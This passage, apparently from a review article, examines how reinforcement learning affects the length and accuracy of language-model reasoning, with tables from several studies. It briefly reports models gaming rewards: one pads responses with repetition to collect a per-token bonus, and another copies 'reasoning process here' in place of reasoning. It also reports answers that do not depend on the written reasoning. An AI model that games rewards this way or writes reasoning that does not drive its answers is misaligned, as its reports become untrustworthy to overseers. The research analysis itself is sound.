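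| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

The gap is widest for the two reasoning models, whose incorrect responses to MATH500 were more than three times as long as their correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues take the table as evidence that concise reasoning is correlated with accuracy. They suggest that long responses are more likely to reach a dead end, such as endless repetition, from which the model is unlikely to recover.

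But each average pools easy and hard questions, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times in 500 tokens each and is right nine times. It answers a hard question ten times in 5,000 tokens each and is right twice. The average lengths are:

$$\text{right: } \frac{9\times 500+2\times 5{,}000}{11}\approx 1{,}318 \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{1\times 500+8\times 5{,}000}{9}=4{,}500$$

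Wrong answers are more than three times as long on average, yet length makes no difference to accuracy on either question.

Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem, and the shorter responses still tend to be more accurate, as they were for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hassid and colleagues in which QwQ-32B's shortest responses to competition problems were 2 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens.

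Even this doesn't show that extra text causes errors. A model that makes a mistake may keep writing because it can't find a satisfactory answer, in which case the error causes the length. Still, the greater accuracy of shorter responses may partly explain why ordinary GRPO shortened the responses of already trained reasoning models in the SAGE experiments.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

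A more basic possibility is that the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, so that neither the checks nor the rest of the text affects the result. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ is its probability after all $T$ tokens, their measure is:

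$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the answer is as likely at the start as at the end, CIR is zero. If its probability stays at 10% until the last step and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.53 with base-2 logarithms. Adding an equally long passage that only confirms the answer would halve this to about 0.27, because the probability would not change during that passage.

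Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating a matrix or counting letters, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell during training in 19 of the tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up copying the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of reasoning.

The researchers also trained models to answer directly. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on the tasks where the reasoning had ended up unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow. On the remaining tasks, the models trained with reasoning were about 18 points more accurate. A reward for correct answers can therefore improve a model without making it rely on the reasoning it writes, especially if the task doesn't require written reasoning.

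Hard mathematics gave the opposite result. Training on the most difficult level of MATH raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and the reasoning became longer and more detailed. This is some of the better evidence that longer responses can contain reasoning the model uses. But CIR covers the whole chain of thought, so the increase could come from writing out more intermediate steps rather than from checking them.

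Yu and colleagues raised CIR on eight tasks where it had been near zero. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the intermediate steps spelled out and the final answers removed, and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. With 64 examples, CIR ended at around 0.4, compared with 0.05 without fine-tuning, and accuracy was also higher. Because the examples contained no final answers to imitate, the improvement probably came from learning to work through the steps.

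## Whether accuracy depends on longer responses

A model can rely on its written reasoning without needing all of it. Accuracy and length often rise together during training, but this can't show whether the extra length caused the gain in accuracy. Better evidence comes from training that rewards longer responses, training that makes responses shorter, and runs in which responses shrank while accuracy rose.

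### Rewarding length directly

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions about the position, depth and number of objects in images. When the base version was trained, its responses first got shorter, as it stopped writing HTML code, and then grew longer along with accuracy. On CV-Bench, a test of similar skills, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 59.5%.

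The researchers also trained a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its responses shrank to a stock sentence, such as a promise to measure the distance from the camera to each object, followed by the answer. Accuracy still rose from 55.6% to at least 63.6%, higher than the base version reached with its longer responses. Accuracy also rose when the researchers froze the language model and trained only the rest of the system, so a better method of reasoning can't explain that gain.

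To bring back longer reasoning, Zhou and colleagues added 0.001 to the reward for every token. A correct answer earned 1, and the right format earned another 1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in a group, so when every response in the group was correct, the length bonus could count as much as correctness. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, the model was asked where a giraffe stood relative to a person. It wrote that the person was not directly above the giraffe, not directly below it and not in front of it, and continued in this way until it reached the token limit.

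The run is good evidence that length by itself doesn't improve accuracy, and it is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with placeholder tokens. But it is a weak test of whether useful reasoning needs more tokens, because the bonus was the same for every token and repetition is the easiest way to produce more of them.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which. In the main run, average response length grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 in about 1,000 steps. By the end of training, accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. Longer responses could plausibly help on these puzzles, since each additional person doubles the number of possible solutions.

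Xie and colleagues then compared two runs that used the same algorithm and starting model. Responses became slightly shorter in one run while accuracy improved significantly, and kept growing in the other without any improvement in accuracy. They conclude that changes in length are probably a by-product of training, not a cause of better reasoning. But the runs also differed in their training settings and in the difficulty of the puzzles, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. It does show that growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement on these puzzles.

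### Runs in which responses became shorter

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. As a baseline for other methods, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models on MATH and on DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, using a close relative of GRPO with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent and chain-of-thought length in tokens.

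| Model and problems | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 17.1 → 42.7 | 327 → 321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepScaleR | 10.1 → 28.6 | 355 → 295 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, MATH | 21.2 → 55.9 | 222 → 452 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, DeepScaleR | 14.0 → 38.3 | 218 → 454 |

Accuracy rose to between 2.5 and 2.8 times its starting value in every row, although response length doubled in Qwen and stayed level or fell in Llama. A large improvement therefore didn't require longer responses. Part of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, since the starting scores are low for instruction-tuned models. Qwen gained more percentage points than Llama, perhaps partly because its responses grew longer.

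In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on MATH problems with ordinary GRPO and found opposite trends in response length. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.9 → 11.1 | 391 → 3,115 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 → 41.0 | 5,237 → 3,772 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 → 51.2 | 4,736 → 3,620 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the starting models. They say Gemma had learned to answer briefly in earlier training, while the Qwen models began with repetitive text that they learned to cut. The reported lengths should be treated with some caution because all three final averages exceed the paper's stated output limit of 3,072 tokens, but the direction of change is clear. The model whose responses grew eightfold gained the least accuracy.

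Much of Gemma's added text may have been useless. On AIME 2024, its average response grew from 418 tokens to 3,183, but it solved no problems before or after training. Its average length after training was similar on every test, from 2,938 tokens on MATH to 3,205 on AMC, though the tests differ greatly in difficulty. This suggests that many responses ran until the software cut them off. Wang and colleagues say that longer responses were more likely to succeed and that training therefore reinforced them. That could explain the gain on MATH, from 21.3% to 31.0%, but not why the model wrote about as much on the other tests.

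Responses also became shorter in Tang, Ye and colleagues' *CodeReasoner* (2025), which trained models to work out what a program does without running it. In a typical task, the model predicts the output of a short Python function for a given input. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on reasoning written by QwQ-32B. The model learned to trace a program step by step, but also to keep reconsidering. In one case, it switched endlessly between saying an input should be a string and saying it should be a list.

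They then applied GRPO with a reward of 2 for a correct answer within 4,096 tokens and 0 otherwise. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, so the share of correct responses rose from 30% to 90%. Average length fell, and the share of responses over the limit dropped from about 35% to 5%. Even if all the additional responses that fit within the limit were correct, they would account for only 30 of the 60 percentage points gained, so at least half of the improvement came from responses that would have fit anyway.

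The limit favored shorter responses, so this decline was not entirely spontaneous. The model still needed its chain of thought, though not as much text as it had learned to imitate. When Tang and colleagues made it answer directly, its average score over eight tasks was 48.9%, compared with 77.1% with reasoning and 59.0% for the original model before any of this training.

In another experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the chain of thought almost disappeared. They replaced the reward for a correct answer with the log-probability of a reference answer:

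$$R=\log \pi(a^{*}\mid p,z)$$

Here $p$ is the problem, $z$ is the model's chain of thought, $a^{*}$ is the reference answer and $\pi$ is the model. The reward is high when the chain of thought makes the reference answer likely, so the method also works for long proofs that a simple rule can't check.

On the mathematics problems with short answers, length dipped early in training and then recovered, but on long proofs it stayed low. Llama's chain of thought fell from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5, including the tokens that mark the format. Although training had removed the reasoning, Llama's perplexity on the reference proofs improved from 3.62 to 3.04, the same value it reached through ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs without any reasoning.

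The researchers found a likely cause. In the starting models, longer chains of thought tended to make the reference answer less probable, so training on this reward would favor shorter ones, just as a reward for correct answers favors long responses when those are more accurate. Penalizing short chains of thought prevented the collapse but made performance worse, as did a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

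Reasoning may still be useful for writing proofs. Lower perplexity on reference proofs doesn't mean that the model can write a valid proof of its own. Training may also have been too short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that training with JEPO, a similar reward, ran about ten times longer on long answers and eventually did better than fine-tuning without reasoning.

Length also depends on what else the reward includes. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about recordings. A second model graded the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it relied on sounds actually present in the recording. Because longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, the researchers added a term that falls steadily as the response grows:

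$$R_{\text{length}}=1-\frac{\text{tokens of reasoning}}{L}$$

$L$ is a reference length that sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms push length in opposite directions, and Yu and colleagues report that it stabilized without collapsing. On MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.8% on perception questions, but only from 79.8% to 80.5% on reasoning questions. Most of the improvement was in recognizing what the recordings contained, which more deliberation alone would not obviously improve.

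### Shortening a model that already reasons at length

Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases. The first uses hard problems to improve reasoning and allows responses to grow. The second uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally, which should make responses shorter. They relied on DeepSeek's work for the first phase and started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output.

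For the second phase, Fatemi and colleagues chose eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. The model wrote eight responses to each. A correct boxed answer received a reward of 1, a wrong boxed answer received −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer received −1. They used PPO because GRPO stalls once the model solves all eight problems every time.

The table shows accuracy in percent and average length in tokens, before and after the second phase.

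| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Responses to the mathematics tests became 37% to 63% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly in all six mathematics comparisons, although Fatemi and colleagues describe it as preserved or even improved. Average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, the multiple-choice science test, and some of that gain may come from the penalty for leaving out the box, if the original models often left it out. The losses on AIME and AMC were less than one problem each, but those on MATH500 were 16 and 13 problems out of 500, which are harder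 to dismiss as noise. The researchers chose to report a stage of training with short responses and reasonable accuracy, and they note that other stages were more accurate or shorter.

The result looks better when the model always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling. Under this setting, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70% on MATH500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024, while the model with shortened responses scored 81% and 23.3%. The second phase therefore made the model less dependent on random sampling, which is a benefit even if it lowered accuracy somewhat under the usual test conditions.

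Shrivastava and colleagues, who measured how much Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses grew, tried to prevent growth during training instead of reversing it later. Their Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) samples extra responses to each question and trains the model on only some of them. One version keeps the shortest responses, and another keeps those with the highest reward per token. GFPO calculates advantages within the group it keeps and gives all other responses an advantage of zero.

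Suppose the model writes eight responses, of which GFPO keeps the four shortest:

| Response | Tokens | Kept | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | Yes | +1 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | Yes | −1 |
| Correct | 4,000 | Yes | +1 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | Yes | −1 |
| Correct | 9,000 | No | 0 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | No | 0 |
| Correct | 12,000 | No | 0 |
| Wrong | 15,000 | No | 0 |

The reward doesn't need a length term. The model still learns to prefer correct answers, but it never receives a reward for a correct answer that took 9,000 or 12,000 tokens.

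GFPO avoided 46% to 71% of the length that GRPO added on tests of mathematics, science and programming by keeping only the shortest responses, while accuracy held up. Selecting by reward per token avoided 71% to 85%, which on AIME 2025 would reduce the average response from 14,800 tokens to about 11,500–12,000. Most of the added length was therefore unnecessary for the gain in accuracy that accompanied it. But GFPO also samples more responses per question than GRPO, which gives it more chances to find a short correct one, so some of the accuracy it retained may depend on that extra computation.

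### Where shortening starts to cost accuracy

The method of shortening matters as well as the final length. In *GRPO-VPS*, the researchers compared GRPO with two methods that give separate credit to different parts of a response. S-GRPO stops responses early at several points and gives a smaller reward for a correct answer that comes later. Their own method measures how much each part of the response changes the probability of the correct answer:

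$$\tilde{A}_k=A+1.2\,(C_k-C_{k-1})$$

$A$ is the response's reward minus the group average, and $C_k$ is the probability of the correct answer after part $k$. Suppose a response is correct and half the responses in its group are correct, so that $A$ is 0.5. A part that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 gets an advantage of 0.98. A part that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 gets 0.26, and one that repeats what the model has already established gets about 0.5. The formula gives more credit for progress than for repetition, but it doesn't penalize length.

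| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 3,772 | 51.2 | 3,620 |
| S-GRPO | 39.1 | 3,523 | 49.6 | 3,136 |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6 | 3,355 | 52.3 | 3,121 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, the last two methods produced responses of nearly the same length, but their accuracy differed by 2.7 points. Rewarding early answers lowered accuracy somewhat, while rewarding progress did not. LASER was also clearly more accurate than a strict token cap at about the same average length. *GRPO-VPS* shortened Gemma's responses from 3,115 tokens to 2,399, and Gemma's accuracy went from 11.1% to 11.7%. These accuracy differences are small, and each comes from one comparison on four tests, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the general finding that responses can be shortened without losing accuracy.

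An average also hides differences between problems. Fatemi and colleagues cite earlier research that found each problem has a minimum number of tokens, below which accuracy drops sharply. Suppose one problem needs 500 tokens and another needs 5,000. A model that writes 5,000 for both can shorten its first response to 500, which lowers its average to 2,750 without losing accuracy. If it instead writes 2,750 for each, the average is the same but it fails the harder problem. So there is no single average length below which accuracy starts to fall. Many models released in 2026 let users select a level of effort, which makes sense if the right length depends on the problem and on how much a little more accuracy is worth.

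### Whether long responses were useful during learning

If a trained model remains about as accurate with responses half as long, its final responses were longer than necessary. The model may still have needed long responses earlier, while it was learning to solve the problems, so these experiments don't show that responses never needed to grow.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its short responses and 10% of its long ones, and that each group has 16 responses. The chance that at least one is correct is:

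$$\text{short: } 1-0.99^{16}\approx 15\% \qquad \text{long: } 1-0.90^{16}\approx 81\%$$

GRPO can learn from a group of responses only if at least one is correct, so long responses would give the model something to learn from more than five times as often. Once the model could use the successful method on its first attempt, its responses could become much shorter, even though it might never have found the method without the longer responses.

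The second phase in Fatemi and colleagues' work can't test this, because it starts with models that had already learned from R1's long responses. The same is true of GFPO, LASER and SAGE, which all shortened the responses of models that already reasoned at length. *GRPO-VPS* is more informative, because its Gemma model started with short responses, and its accuracy improved slightly more than under GRPO while its responses grew less. But the method uses the correct answer to grade each part of the response, and this guidance may have replaced some of the exploration that longer responses would otherwise provide.

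Some evidence suggests that long responses aren't always needed early in training. AceReason-Nemotron improved more when training started with a low token cap and raised it than when it started with a high one. But its starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitation, so this doesn't show whether the same is true of a base model.

An experiment could separate the two possibilities by training three copies of the same base model on the same problems:

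| Copy | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Short responses | Short responses |
| B | Unrestricted length | Short responses |
| C | Unrestricted length | Unrestricted length |

Comparing B with C would show whether the finished model still needs its long responses, and comparing A with B would show whether they helped it learn. If B and C were equally accurate but A did worse, the long responses would have been useful during training but unnecessary afterward. If all three were equally accurate, the growth would have contributed little either during training or afterward.

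A and B should have the same length limit in the second half and in the final test. Short responses take less computation, so A could receive many more updates than B for the same total. The researchers would therefore need to compare the copies once with equal numbers of updates and once with equal numbers of generated tokens. They would also need to repeat each run several times, since many of the differences reported in this area are only one or two percentage points.
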